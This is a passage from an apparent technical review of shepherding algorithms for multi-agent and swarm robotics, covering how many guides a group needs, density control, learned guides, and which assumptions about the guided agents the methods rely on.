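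The tests used 46 simulated agents, with the share of followers ranging from none to all. The guide that could both lead and herd always delivered all the agents within the time limit. The guide that could only herd succeeded only when there were no followers, and the guide that could only lead succeeded only when every agent was a follower. The combined guide also handled agents that kept switching between following and avoiding it, although frequent switching slowed it down. It benefits greatly from one extra measurement, but it still needs each agent to either follow or avoid it.

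### Calculating the best path

All these guides follow rules that people designed by hand. A designer can instead decide what counts as a good result, such as a short journey or a tight flock, and have a computer search for the path that best achieves it. *Optimal Control Strategies for Multi-Agent Sheep Herding* (2025) does this with optimal control, a branch of mathematics for finding the inputs that minimise a chosen quantity over time. In *Optimal shepherding and transport of a flock*, Ranganathan, Heyde and colleagues (2022) also treated the guide's movement as an optimisation problem and found three strategies, which they call mustering, droving and driving. Optimisation therefore does not necessarily produce Strömbom's two behaviours.

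The algorithm calculates a path using a model of how the sheep respond, so if the real agents respond differently, the path may not be the best one or may not work at all. Drones may be easier to predict because their designers know how fast they can turn and accelerate. *Shepherding UAV Swarm with Action Prediction Based on Movement Constraints* (2026) uses these limits to help the guide predict where the guided drones will go next.

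### Sweeping behind the flock

Fujioka and Hayashi replaced collecting with a fixed movement pattern called V-formation control, which Fujioka studied further in *Effective Herding in Shepherding Problem in V-formation Control* (2018). The guide keeps moving between three points on an arc behind the flock, one directly behind the centre and one on each side. The arc is far enough out to take in the furthest sheep. The guide sweeps whether or not any sheep has strayed, so it can push a flank inward before a sheep escapes from that side.

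Long and colleagues report that V-formation control succeeded more often than Strömbom's algorithm but generally took longer. This may be because the guide spends time on flanks that do not need attention. Another version turned the V towards the furthest sheep, which restored some of the aim of collecting, but it worked less well than the fixed V.

An earlier algorithm by Bennett and Trafankowski is closer to a handler's commands. The guide circles the flock clockwise if, from where it stands, the flock's centre is to the left of the goal, and anticlockwise if the centre is to the right. It changes direction once it is a set angle past the outermost sheep on that side. The algorithm gave good results in simulation, but they depended heavily on the choice of angle.

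### Spacing several guides along an arc

With several guides, the designer can spread the pressure around the flock, so each guide runs from side to side much less. Pierson and Schwager (2015), in *Bio-Inspired Non-Cooperative Multi-Robot Herding*, place the guides at equal intervals along an arc behind the flock. One continuous rule controls all of them, with no switch between collecting and driving.

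The idea is easiest to see with two guides and one sheep. Both guides stay a distance r from the sheep, and the angle between them, as seen from the sheep, is Δ. In this model, repulsion gets weaker with the square of the distance, so each guide pushes with strength 1/r². Their sideways pushes cancel out, and the sheep moves at speed

v = 2·cos(Δ/2) / r²

If the guides are side by side, Δ is close to zero and the sheep moves at its fastest, 2/r². Its speed falls to half that when they are 120 degrees apart, and to zero when they are on opposite sides. The guides can therefore control the sheep's speed by spreading out or closing up, and steer it by moving round it together. The sheep and its guides behave like a simple vehicle that can drive forward and turn, which engineers already know how to steer to a destination.

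Pierson and Schwager proved that two or more guides using this method will bring one sheep to within a chosen distance of the goal. The proof assumes that the guides can get into position much faster than those positions change. For a flock, they replaced the single sheep's position with the flock's average position and widened the arc as the flock spread out. They had no proof for this version, but in simulation three guides brought ten sheep to the goal.

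When Pierson and Schwager made the sheep repel each other more strongly, the flock spiralled apart. The guides spread out with it and kept its average position close to the goal while the sheep ran off in all directions. Their rule produces smooth movement and has a mathematical guarantee for one sheep, but it gives up the collecting behaviour that would pull a loose flock back together. It also needs at least two guides, which must coordinate their positions.

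*Autonomous Shepherding Behaviors of Multiple Target Steering Robots* (Lee and Kim, 2017) shows in simulation that guides can form an arc without such coordination if each one pushes only the sheep nearest to it towards the goal and keeps its distance from the other guides. Each guide needs only to see its own surroundings and know where the goal is. But the method relies on the rest of the flock following the sheep at the edge, and a guide working alone does not collect scattered groups.

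### Guides that compute and remember nothing

The simplest guides are those of Özdemir, Gauci and Groß (2017), in *Shepherding with Robots That Do Not Compute*. Each simulated robot's sensor detects the first object straight ahead, but not how far away it is, and each of the four possible readings sets the speeds of the two wheels. The best set of speeds, as fractions of the maximum, was:

| First object ahead | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement |
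|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.85 | Curves to the right |
| A sheep | 0.01 | 1.00 | Turns sharply left |
| Another guide | 0.55 | 0.61 | Goes nearly straight, at reduced speed |
| The goal | 1.00 | 0.94 | Goes almost straight, at high speed |

These eight numbers are the guide's entire program. When it sees nothing, it curves right until a sheep comes into view, then turns left, away from the sheep. Repeating these turns takes it clockwise around the flock. Its path straightens when it sees the goal, so the circling guides gradually drift toward the goal and take the sheep with them.

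The robots do no calculations while herding, but finding the eight numbers beforehand took 2.4 million simulated trials. Özdemir and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries out many sets of numbers and makes new ones based on the most successful. They ran 30 searches of 80 generations, with 20 candidate sets in each generation and 50 trials per set.

This design works even though the simulated sheep repel each other. The guides repel them more strongly, so a ring of guides squeezes them into a compact group. In Strömbom's model, the sheep are attracted to each other, so one guide is enough. Here the guides have to keep the flock together, and the standard test used ten of them for only 20 sheep. The guides' top speed was also twice that of the sheep.

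The same ten guides could herd up to about 70 sheep. With more sheep they did worse, probably because the other robots blocked their view of the goal. Özdemir and colleagues then gave the guides a sensor that could detect the goal behind other robots, and repeated the search with six possible readings. Ten of the new guides could herd 100 sheep, in about twice the time they needed for 20.

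## How many guides does a group need?

One guide could herd a hundred of Strömbom's simulated sheep because the sheep were attracted to each other. Bacteria, droplets of spilled oil and many robots do not flock, so guides have to steer them more or less individually. The number of guides needed then depends on how many agents there are, how thinly they are spread and how far the guides can see.

*Shepherding control and herdability in complex multiagent systems* (Lama and di Bernardo, 2024) defines a group as "herdable" by a given number of guides if those guides can bring at least a set fraction of it to the goal in finite time. The fraction is usually 99%, though the paper also reports results for 90% and 95%. Network theorists use the word differently. *Herding Positive, Complex Networks* (Ruf, Egerstedt and Shamma, 2018) defines a network as herdable if outside signals can push the value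 at every node above any chosen threshold.

The symbols vary too. Lama and di Bernardo write N for the number of guides and M for the number of guided agents, but *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (di Bernardo, 2026) uses M for the number of guides. Here, G is the number of guides and A is the number of guided agents.

### A model without flocking

In Lama and di Bernardo's model, the guided agents wander at random and take no notice of each other. They flee only from guides closer than 2.5 units of distance. A guide at distance d adds this much to an agent's velocity, directed away from the guide:

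3 × (2.5 − d)

An agent one unit from a guide therefore flees at a speed of 4.5, while an agent three units away does not react. Guides can move at a speed of 8, slightly faster than an agent's top speed when fleeing one guide (7.5). If the two speeds are too similar, guide and agent can get stuck in an endless chase.

Everyone starts at random positions in a disc of radius R. The goal is a smaller disc in the middle, with a fifth of the radius. Each guide sees only as far as a distance ξ (the Greek letter xi) and follows three rules:

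1. If no agent is in view, head for the goal.
2. Otherwise, choose the agent in view that is furthest from the goal, leaving out any that are closer to another visible guide.
3. Go to a point 1.25 units beyond that agent, on the side away from the goal, so that it flees inwards.

The guides do not communicate, and none knows where every guide and agent is. They have no rule for forming a ring, but they form one because each keeps going to the outermost agent it can see. The ring then closes in on the goal.

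### The square-root law

The guides have to find all the agents and push them inwards faster than they wander outwards. Guides with unlimited sight only have to do the pushing. In that case, the simulations showed that the smallest sufficient number of guides, G*, grows with the square root of the number of agents:

G* ∝ √A

Lama and di Bernardo explain this by noting that the agents fill an area while the guides line its edge. Counting the agents on the edge makes the argument more concrete. If A agents are spread evenly over a disc of radius r, the typical distance between neighbours is r√(π/A). The edge is 2πr long, so the outermost row contains about

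2πr / (r√(π/A)) = 2√(πA) ≈ 3.5√A

agents. The radius cancels out, so the result is the same whether a bigger group takes up more space or packs more tightly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one guide can hold back seven agents on the edge:

| Guided agents | Agents on the edge | Guides needed | Agents per guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| 400 | 71 | 10 | 40 |
| 1,600 | 142 | 20 | 80 |

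Four times as many agents need only twice as many guides, so each guide handles more agents in a larger group. The law gives only these proportions. The number of guides needed for 100 agents depends on how fast the guides and agents move and how much the agents wander, and has to be found by simulation.

The law also assumes a flat field. A group of drones in the air fills a volume, and its guides would have to cover the surface of that volume. By the same reasoning, the number of guides would grow as A^(2/3), so four times as many drones would need about 2.5 times as many guides. Lama and di Bernardo simulated only the flat case.

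### Why a thinly spread group needs more guides

When the guides have limited sight, the square-root law holds only above a certain number of agents. Below that number, a smaller group can need more guides than a larger one in the same space.

This happens because guides find distant agents by moving from one agent to the next. A guide near the middle of the field sees an agent further out and goes to it, then sees another beyond that, and continues until it reaches the edge. If the agents are too sparse, the guide comes to a gap wider than it can see across. It then turns back towards the goal with the agents it has found, and those beyond the gap wander away. Extra guides help because together they can see more of the field.

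Lama and di Bernardo describe the stepping stones with what they call a herdability graph. Each agent is a node, and a line joins any two agents that are no more than ξ apart, so a guide that has found one of them can also see the other. With few agents, the graph consists of many small, separate clusters. As the number of agents rises, the clusters merge, and at a fairly sharp point most of the agents belong to a single large cluster. Physicists call this point the percolation threshold. Lama and di Bernardo estimated it by generating random graphs, and found

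A_low ≈ 4.60 × (R/ξ)²

For a disc of radius 50 and a sight distance ξ of 10, this gives 4.60 × 25 = 115 agents. At the threshold, each agent has on average about 4.6 others within sight distance, ignoring the edge of the disc. The critical density therefore depends only on ξ. For ξ = 10, it is about 1.5 agents per 10-by-10 square.

The prediction is fairly close to what happened in the herding simulations:

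| Disc radius R | Sight distance ξ | Predicted threshold | Observed, for 99% success | Observed, for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 115 | 121 | 64 |
| 100 | 10 | 460 | 484 | 256 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,840 | 2,025 | 961 |
| 400 | 10 | 7,360 | 6,889 | 3,721 |
| 400 | 80 | 115 | 144 | 81 |

The observed figures are approximate because the researchers read them off plots by eye. They tested only square numbers of agents, so 121 and 144 are neighbouring values. The prediction is much less accurate for 90% success, probably because the guides can then lose a few distant agents and still succeed.

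Better sensors can therefore replace some of the guides. In a disc of radius 100, increasing the guides' sensing range from 10 to 20 units cuts the predicted threshold from 460 agents to 115. A group of 200 is well below the first threshold but above the second.

Restless agents also had a lower threshold than calm ones. Their movement keeps making and breaking links in the graph, and a fast guide can use a link that exists only briefly. Very calm agents need few guides to hold them in, so success with them depends mainly on having enough agents to lead the guides to the edge.

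The threshold exists partly because lost agents never come back. Lama and di Bernardo also simulated a closed world in which an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the other. There the lost agents eventually wandered to the goal and the guides caught them, even below the threshold. All of these results come from simulation.

### Controlling density

Tracking every agent becomes impractical in a very large group. One option is to control only some of the agents at any moment. In *Multi-robot Implicit Control of Massive Herds* (Sebastián, Montijano and Sagüés, 2022), a few robots keep changing which agents they control directly. Another option is to control the group's density, meaning how crowded each part of the field is, rather than individual agents.

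Di Lorenzo, Maffettone and di Bernardo (2024), in *A Continuification-Based Control Solution for Large-Scale Shepherding*, take the second approach. They choose a density for the guided agents that is high at the goal and almost zero elsewhere. Left alone, wandering agents spread out from crowded places to empty ones, so the guides have to push them back at the same rate. If ρ is the desired density and D measures how much the agents wander, the required velocity at each point is

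v = D·∇ρ/ρ

where ∇ρ is the direction and steepness of the rise in density. The method then works backwards to find an arrangement of guides whose combined repulsion produces this velocity everywhere. Finally, each guide gets its own speed and direction so that together they settle into that arrangement.

The calculation also gives a minimum number of guides. If m is the smallest share of the whole population, guides included, that has to consist of guides, then

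G = A·m/(1 − m)

In the main simulation, m was about 0.28, so 720 agents needed 280 guides. Here four times as many agents need four times as many guides, which seems to contradict the square-root law.

The difference comes from how the model sets a guide's strength. Di Lorenzo and colleagues divide each guide's push by the total number of agents and guides, so a guide gets weaker as the population grows. If its strength stayed constant, this calculation would give the same number of guides regardless of the number of agents, because the agents do not interact and one push can move every agent within range. In Lama and di Bernardo's model, a guide affects only agents within 2.5 units and chases one at a time. A claim about the number of guides is therefore hard to interpret without knowing each guide's range and strength.

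Once the 280 guides were in position, 92% of the agents were inside the goal region, which meets the 90% standard for herdability but not the 99% one. The researchers also tested the method on the Robotarium, a set of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech. Twenty real robots guided 80 simulated agents, and the share inside the goal rose from 11% to 100%. By the ratio in the first simulation, 80 agents should have needed about 31 guides, but the Robotarium has only 20 robots. The formula gives the number of guides needed to hold the agents in one exact pattern, and keeping them inside a circle can take fewer.

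The method comes with a proof that the agents' density converges to the desired density if the desired density's shape meets certain conditions. But the proof treats the group as a continuous fluid, which is accurate only for very large numbers of agents. It also assumes a field that wraps around at the edges, so agents cannot escape permanently. The guides adjust to each other's positions but not to the agents', so they would not compensate if the agents responded differently from the model.

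di Bernardo's review describes other work on some of these problems. In one version, for leaders and followers in one dimension, the leaders correct their positions according to how the followers are actually spread out. This reduced the remaining error by up to 90% when something disturbed the system. Lama, di Bernardo and Klapp (2025) derived density equations for guides that choose which agents to chase, a decision the earlier equations left out. Nobody has yet worked out how large the errors are when a method designed for a continuous density controls a finite number of agents, and di Bernardo calls this the leading open challenge.

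The review also says that density control can regulate arbitrarily large groups with few guides. The simulation does not show this, because it used 280 guides for 720 agents, and Di Lorenzo and colleagues leave control with a limited number of guides to future work.

### Two guides and a large group

*Sparse shepherding control of large-scale multi-agent systems via Reinforcement Learning*, by Catello, Napolitano and colleagues (2025), uses only two guides. It models the guides individually and the agents they guide as a density. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in simulation, receives a score and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. Here the score depended on how closely the agents would match the desired density if the guides stayed where they were, with a small penalty when the guides moved. Training took about 27 minutes on a desktop computer.

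The agents could move in only two directions around a ring. The trained guides took up good positions after about four units of time and stopped. The agents drifted into place over the next 85 or so. A constant disturbance of up to 20% of the guides' top speed raised the final error by at most 9%.

Two guides were enough partly because they were very strong. Together they have 30% of the population's total "mass", which determines how hard they push in the model. That is close to the 28% in Di Lorenzo and colleagues' simulation, but concentrated in two guides instead of 280. The guides could also adjust how strongly they repelled the agents during the run, which reduced the error by about 31%. A robot might make this adjustment with a louder sound or a brighter light, if the agents responded to it, but a sheepdog has less control over how frightening it is.

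One central controller directs both guides and does not observe the agents while it works. Catello and colleagues tested it only in simulation and have no proof that it always converges.

### Guides that learn which agent to chase

In *Hierarchical Learning-Based Control for Multi-Agent Shepherding of Stochastic Autonomous Agents*, Napolitano, Covone and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train guides to herd agents that do not flock. The guides were not given the agents' rule for fleeing and had to learn from experience where to stand.

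Training had two stages. In the first, one guide learned to drive one agent to the goal. It lost points for being far from the agent, for leaving the agent far from the goal, for moving too much, and for entering the goal region, where it might scatter agents that had already arrived. In the second, two guides with this skill learned which of five agents to chase. They shared one score, based on how far the remaining agents were from the goal, and could not tell each other their choices. They learned to pick different agents most of the time, although the score did not directly reward this.

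The two guides succeeded in all 1,000 test runs. An earlier method by Auletta and colleagues, in which each guide always chases the furthest agent in its own sector, also succeeded every time but took longer. Its guides ran back and forth between distant agents, and agents that had reached the goal wandered out again. Pierson and Schwager's arc, which relies on the group staying together, succeeded in only 8.7% of runs. With agents that did flock, the arc succeeded in 96.8% of runs and took 28 seconds on average to gather them, while the learned method succeeded in 99.8% and took 12 seconds.

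A neural network trained on two guides and five agents has a fixed number of inputs, so it cannot directly handle a larger group. Napolitano and colleagues solved this by showing each guide only the nearest other guide and the five nearest agents. Five guides then gathered 50 agents without further training. This shows that the method scales, but it does not test the square-root law, because the researchers did not look for the smallest number of guides that would work.

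They also tried the method on the Robotarium, where two robots herded five others into the goal in 62.3 seconds. The guides succeeded with real wheels and imperfect sensors, even though their training had included neither. But the five guided robots were programmed to flee as in the model, so the test cannot show whether other agents would respond the same way.

Some agents also have aims of their own. *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with an attacking swarm. Its program chooses a formation for the whole team of guides instead of controlling each one separately. The program was trained against many kinds of attack so that it could respond to new ones. It worked with dozens of robots in simulation, and an experiment with ten real robots showed that it was practical.

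### How many dogs would be enough if they behaved perfectly?

All the numbers so far depend on how well the guides behave, and a group might need fewer guides if they were cleverer. Optimal control could in principle find the minimum by calculating the best possible paths for one dog, then two, and so on, until there are enough dogs to get the sheep to the pen. *Optimal Control Strategies for Multi-Agent Sheep Herding* proposes estimating the number of dogs this way. In its model, the sheep flee from all the dogs, most strongly from the closest, and are not attracted to each other. The best paths keep the sheep close to the pen, and the dogs fairly close too, with as little acceleration as possible.

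The difficulty is the size of the calculation. With G dogs and A sheep, the computer has to solve for 8(G + A) quantities that all change together over time. That is 24 quantities for two dogs and one sheep, and 880 for ten dogs and 100 sheep. The first solver often failed to converge, and it got worse as the number of animals increased.

A second method uses a linear approximation of the sheep's response and recalculates it as the animals move. This made larger groups possible. In an example with four dogs and three sheep, one or two dogs typically went after each sheep. But the approximation is poor when a dog is close to a sheep, because the repulsion changes sharply over a short distance. Dogs sometimes stayed beside a sheep, making small movements that achieved nothing.

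This happened most when the sheep outnumbered the dogs, which is the case a farmer cares about. The failures come from the approximation and not from the sheep, so they do not mean that such flocks need more dogs. The study, which was done entirely in simulation, therefore gives no general figure for how many dogs are enough.

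## What does shepherding assume about the guided agents?

Adding guides or planning their paths better helps only if the guided agents respond as the model predicts. The standard algorithm relies on seven assumptions about the agents and their surroundings:

- They are slower than the guide.
- They flee directly away from the guide.
- The guide can see all of them.
- They stay together.
- They move over open ground.
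- They all keep working.
- They all respond in the same way.

Researchers have dropped these assumptions in simulation, one or two at a time, and looked for shepherding methods that work without them. Many of these methods avoid one assumption by relying more heavily on another.

### Speed

The standard guide gains half a metre per step on an agent that is running away. Closing a 20-metre lead takes 40 steps, during which the agent runs another 40 metres. A guide that is no faster than the agents never catches up, so it cannot get to the far side of a fleeing stray to push it back.

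Hoshi, Iimura and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Herding Algorithm with a Single Shepherd Regarding Agents' Moving Speeds*, ran Strömbom's algorithm with different step lengths for the guide and the agents. Herding usually succeeded as long as every agent was slower than the guide, even when the agents' speeds differed. Long and colleagues mention one exception, when the slowest agent was much slower than the average. Such an agent probably keeps falling behind, and the guide has to go back for it repeatedly. Hoshi and colleagues also tried a three-dimensional version, which would suit drones or fish, and found that the guide could handle a wider range of speeds than in two dimensions.

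Shepherding assumes that the guide is faster than the agents it guides. An engineer can often meet this assumption by building a faster guide. A real sheepdog has a smaller speed advantage than the simulated one.

### Erratic agents and unreliable sensors

Real agents do not flee exactly away from the guide. Tsunoda, Sueoka and Osuka simulated sheep that fled in a slightly wrong direction, with the error drawn at random from a bell curve. According to Long and colleagues, the guide began to struggle once the standard deviation of the error reached 8 degrees. An agent that flees 10 metres at 8 degrees off course ends up only 1.4 metres to one side.

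The limit of 8 degrees probably depends on the model. Strömbom's agents have a random term of weight 0.3, which can turn a push of strength one by up to 17 degrees. His guide can still herd them. Tsunoda and colleagues also found that the guide did better when it moved faster, and that the results depended on the parameters.

Nguyen and colleagues compared errors in the guide's influence with errors in its sensing. One guide had 1,000 steps to bring 100 agents to the goal. The researchers disturbed its influence by giving every agent a random push at each step, and its sensing by shifting the position at which the guide saw each agent. They combined seven levels of each error with seven thresholds for switching between collecting and driving, and ran each of the 343 combinations 300 times.

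Influence errors did as much harm as sensing errors ten times as large. When only its sensing was faulty, the guide coped with typical errors of about 30 metres in each coordinate, but influence errors of about 3.5 metres per step stopped it completely.

Simple statistics can explain much of the difference. The guide steers mainly by the flock's average position, and averaging 100 independent errors of 30 metres leaves an error of about 3 metres. But shoves accumulate, so an agent that receives a random shove of 0.6 metres at every step is typically about 6 metres off course after 100 steps, unless cohesion pulls it back. The shoves also reached agents that the guide was not pushing, so the test is more relevant to erratic agents, such as robots in a strong wind, than to a clumsy guide.

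The best threshold depended on the kind of error. With poor sensing, the guide did better when it collected less often, presumably because many of the apparent strays had not strayed. With somewhat erratic agents and fairly good sensing, it did better when it collected more often. Its success rate rose from about 95% to nearly 100%, although the job took more steps. Nguyen and colleagues want to build a guide that adjusts its own threshold, but it would first have to work out which kind of error it faces.

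### Guides with limited sight

Sensing errors are less of a problem than not seeing some of the agents at all. In *Steering herds away from dangers in dynamic environments* (Van Havermaet, Simoens and colleagues, 2023), Strömbom's algorithm mostly failed when the guide had only a local camera, while Tsunoda's rule of pushing the agent furthest from the goal succeeded. A guide behind the flock can easily see the agents at the back, and one of these is usually the furthest from the goal. Strömbom's algorithm needs the flock's centre, which the guide cannot calculate when it sees only part of the flock.

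Li, Ogura and Wakamiya (2025), in *Swarm shepherding using bearing-only measurements*, gave their guides even less information. Each guide can measure directions but not distances, and it cannot see an agent that is almost in line with a nearer one. At each step it uses the directions to the leftmost agent, the rightmost agent and the goal. It treats the flock's centre as midway between those two agents.

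If the flock and the goal are more than 60 degrees apart as seen by the guide, the guide is not yet behind the flock, so it circles round. Otherwise, it starts to drive the flock. It heads for one edge of the flock until that edge is within 10 degrees of the goal's direction, then turns towards the other edge. This produces the same kind of zigzag as Strömbom's algorithm. Because the guide cannot judge how close the agents are, it aims 20 degrees outside the edge to avoid running into them.

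Li and colleagues tested 1 to 10 guides on three separate flocks, with 110 agents in all, and ran 20 trials for each number of guides. Small teams of guides often failed, but the success rate reached 100% as the teams grew. With seven guides, the researchers also rounded the measured angles more and more coarsely. Slight rounding did no harm and may have saved time, because the guides stopped reacting to trivial changes. Heavy rounding made the guides scatter the flocks.

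The guides also have to tell each other in which direction they see the centre of their flock. When Li and colleagues removed this communication, the guides duplicated each other's movements, so extra guides did not help. The method also relies on cohesion, because the guides steer by the edges of the flock and the rest have to follow. It tended to fail with agents that kept further apart and fled more strongly.

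In Van Havermaet and colleagues' method, the guides surround the herd, so no guide needs to see all of it. If agents stay at least a distance z from every guide, a closed ring of guides with gaps smaller than 2z contains them, because no agent can pass between two neighboring guides. Each guide senses only its own surroundings and passes what it detects to nearby guides. When a danger appears, the guides between it and the herd move in and push the herd away.

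The researchers simulated fish using four models that differed in which neighbours each fish reacted to, such as the nearest few or all those it could see. The guides always succeeded if there were enough of them and the herd stayed together.

### Groups that do not stay together

Shepherding depends more on cohesion among the guided agents than on full sight or a precise response. In simulations by Napolitano and colleagues, Pierson and Schwager's arc of guides, which steers the centre of the flock, rarely succeeded when the agents did not flock.

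In *Multi-robot obstacle-aware shepherding of non-cohesive target agents*, Tomaselli, Covone and colleagues (2026) gave the arc a harder test, with agents that did not flock and a rectangular obstacle in the way. They added a standard route-finding algorithm to plan the best way around the obstacle. Over 50 runs, the arc caught an average of 5% of the agents, while their own method caught all of them every time. The test removed both cohesion and open ground, so it cannot separate the two effects. But since the arc also failed on open ground in Napolitano's simulations, the lack of cohesion is probably enough to explain the result.

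In Tomaselli and colleagues' method, each guide chases one outlying agent at a time, as in the model of Lama and di Bernardo. The method doesn't rely on the flock's centre, but it needs more guides. Tomaselli's team used ten for 100 agents, whereas Strömbom's flock needs only one.

### Obstacles

Strömbom's guide has no rule for what to do when a wall blocks its path or its target point is inside a building. An obstacle can also split the flock, and the guide may press agents against a wall by pushing them straight towards the goal.

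*The Limits of Reactive Shepherding Approaches for Swarm Guidance* (El-Fiqi, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) studied how such conditions affect guides that react only to what they currently sense. Success rates fell as obstacles became denser and the sheep started out more scattered, according to *Planning-Assisted Context-Sensitive Autonomous Shepherding of Dispersed Robotic Swarms in Obstacle-Cluttered Environments* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2023).

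Liu and colleagues address this by planning ahead. Their program first sorts the scattered sheep into small flocks. It then treats the flocks as cities in the travelling salesperson problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a list of places. The guide drives the first flock to the second, drives the two together to the third, and so on until it has taken them all to the goal. A path planner routes both the sheep and the guide around obstacles. When the guide moves to a new position, it tries to stay far enough from the sheep not to disturb them.

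Unlike the salesperson in the travelling salesman problem, who only has to move himself, a guide has to move sheep whose responses it cannot fully predict. It can therefore only estimate the effort each leg of the journey will take, and it has to correct its path as it goes. *Large-Scale Swarm Control in Cluttered Environments* combines similar elements, using several coordinated guides that each work on part of the swarm. It reports a 100% success rate in simulations with up to 3,000 agents among obstacles.

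Tomaselli and colleagues' method does not need a map. When an obstacle blocks an agent's way to the goal, the guide moves round to the agent's side and pushes it along the obstacle's edge until the way is clear. The guide also slides along the edges of obstacles, because if they only repelled it, the repulsion could cancel its attraction to a point on the other side and leave it stuck. In one simulation, ten guides brought 100 agents past seven obstacles and into the goal in 178 seconds. The method assumes that obstacles have no hollows where an agent could get trapped, and that they are far enough apart for a guide to deal with one at a time.

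### How one broken robot can hold up the guide forever

If a robot breaks down and stops moving while the rest of the swarm moves on, it ends up far enough from the swarm's centre to count as a stray, and the guide goes back to collect it. The guide stops a short distance away, as its rules require. A working robot would then flee, but the broken one stays where it is, so at the next step the guide applies the same rules to the same stray and doesn't move either.

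While the guide waits, the other robots move away from it until they are out of its range, which takes the centre even further from the broken robot. The guide does not record how long it has waited, so it keeps waiting indefinitely.

*Iterative shepherding control for agents with heterogeneous responsivity* (Himo, Ogura and Wakamiya, 2022) showed in simulation that Tsunoda's rule has the same weakness. When the agent furthest from the goal was unresponsive to the guide, the guide kept trying to herd it and made no progress. The paper's examples of unresponsive agents are robots whose communication devices have failed and people who panic in an evacuation. These agents still move towards their neighbours.

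Their remedy uses this remaining cohesion. The guide gathers all the responsive agents around the nearest unresponsive one, which then moves with the group. The guide takes the enlarged group to the next unresponsive agent and repeats this until it has picked up all of them and can drive the whole group to the goal.

Himo and colleagues compared the two methods from 100 random starting arrangements for each setting. They recorded how many unresponsive agents a flock could contain before the success rate dropped below 50%. The ranges cover three starting densities:

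| Flock size | Always pushing the furthest agent | Gathering round unresponsive agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1–3 | 8 |
| 30 | 1–3 | 27–28 |
| 50 | 1–2 | 19–42 |

In a flock of 30, two or three responsive agents were enough to bring in the rest. The low figure of 19 comes from the most thinly spread flocks of 50, where the guide had farther to travel and probably ran out of time.

Gathering is slower when the agents are only somewhat unresponsive. When up to half of a flock of 30 responded to the guide a tenth as strongly as normal, both methods generally worked. With 13 or more such agents, always pushing the furthest agent was quicker in over half the runs. At a thousandth of the normal strength, it mostly failed.

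Gathering would not help a robot that cannot move, because neither the guide nor the robot's neighbours can move it. The guide would have to leave it behind, and would need a way to tell an immobile robot from a slow one. Himo and colleagues avoid this problem by telling the guide in advance which agents are unresponsive.

### Recognising what kind of swarm it is

Most swarm control models assume that all the agents are alike and that the designer knows their parameters beforehand. A guide that meets an unfamiliar swarm has to find these things out by watching. In *Swarm Analytics*, Hepworth and colleagues propose that the guide should calculate "information markers", measurements that help identify what the agents are like and who influences whom. These markers use only the agents' positions over time, so the guide needs no extra sensors.

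Some markers are simple, such as an agent's speed, its distance from the centre of the swarm, or how closely its direction matches its neighbours'. Others look for influence. One measure that researchers often use for this is transfer entropy. For two agents, A and B, a simple version is

T(A→B) = H(Bₜ₊₁ | Bₜ) − H(Bₜ₊₁ | Bₜ, Aₜ)

Here H is the uncertainty about B's next movement, given the terms after the vertical bar. T is positive if knowing both A's and B's movements makes B's next movement easier to predict than knowing B's alone. A positive T means A may be influencing B, but it doesn't prove it, because two agents fleeing the same guide, one slightly before the other, can produce the same pattern.

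In *Contextually Aware Intelligent Control Agents for Heterogeneous Swarms*, Hepworth and colleagues use markers to control a guide. They first test various herding settings on many kinds of simulated swarm, both uniform and mixed, and store the results in a library. During the task, the guide measures the markers, identifies the kind of swarm and looks up suitable settings. It still only collects and drives, so it needs little extra computing power. The researchers report that it herded both uniform and mixed swarms successfully.

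The library covers only the kinds of swarm that somebody has already tested. *Shepherding Heterogeneous Flock with Model-Based Discrimination* (Fujioka, Ogura and Wakamiya, 2022) addresses the related problem of telling the members of a mixed flock apart. Solving it would supply the information that Himo and colleagues' guide needs.

### Agents that follow the guide

All the remedies so far require at least some agents to flee from the guide. In 2026, Strömbom and colleagues introduced a guide that can also use agents that approach it. This guide switches to leading when the nearest agent approaches, and it needs no advance information about which agents are followers.

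In the simulation, a follower obeys the same formula as any other agent, except that it is attracted to the guide as strongly as the others are repelled. The researchers raised the share of followers by ten percentage points at a time and ran 100 trials at each level, with a limit of 6,000 steps per trial. A guide that could only herd failed even at the smallest share, 10%, or about five of the 46 agents. The effect of a single follower is less clear.

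The combined guide brought in every mixed group. It still finished within the time limit when each agent had a 1% chance per step of switching between following and fleeing, or about one switch every 100 steps. Without a time limit, it succeeded even when agents switched every other step on average, but it took around 20,000 steps, and a few runs took far longer.

The guide can lead agents that approach it for any reason. Seabirds sometimes mob drones to chase them away, and Strömbom and colleagues suggest that a drone could use this behavior to lead the birds elsewhere. The researchers also hope that the combined method will help with animals that get used to a robot and stop fleeing from it.

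The simulated agents tended more strongly to stay together than those of 2014, with an attraction weight of 1.5 instead of 1.05, and the guide could see all of them. A broken robot would presumably still defeat the guide, which would keep trying to herd it because the robot never approaches. An agent that anticipates the guide could also exploit the switch by approaching to stop the guide from herding the others.

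Each remedy has requirements of its own:

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it | Known remedy | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are slower than the guide | The guide cannot get round a fleeing stray | A faster guide, or a ring of guides already in place | Better or more robots |
| Agents flee directly away from the guide | Erratic agents scatter, and followers crowd the guide | Collect more often; lead the agents that follow | Good sensing; agents that either follow or flee |
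| The guide can see all the agents | The guide cannot locate the flock's centre | Push the furthest visible agent, steer by directions alone, or surround the group | A group that stays together |
| Agents stay together | The guide steers a centre where there may be no agents | Chase agents individually | More guides, and agents close enough together to find |
| The ground is open | Obstacles block the guide or split the flock | Plan a route, or push agents along the edges of obstacles | A map, or simple obstacles that are far apart |
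| All agents keep working | The guide waits beside a broken agent forever | Gather the others round it | An agent that still follows its neighbours, and a guide that knows which one it is |
| All agents respond alike | No single setting suits the whole swarm | Recognise the kind of swarm and change settings | A library that includes that kind of swarm |

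## Does shepherding work with real robots and live animals?

Shepherding has worked outside simulation, but mostly in small trials. In two of the main tests with robots, the guides had only one robot to move. The first robot to herd live animals moved twelve ducks around an arena seven metres wide. In outdoor trials with sheep and wild birds, a person has usually steered the guide. These trials have mainly tested how animals react to the guide, and knowing that is only part of what a herding algorithm needs.

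### Robots guiding robots

Because guided robots flee by design, these trials mainly test whether the guide can cope with the errors of real motors and sensors.

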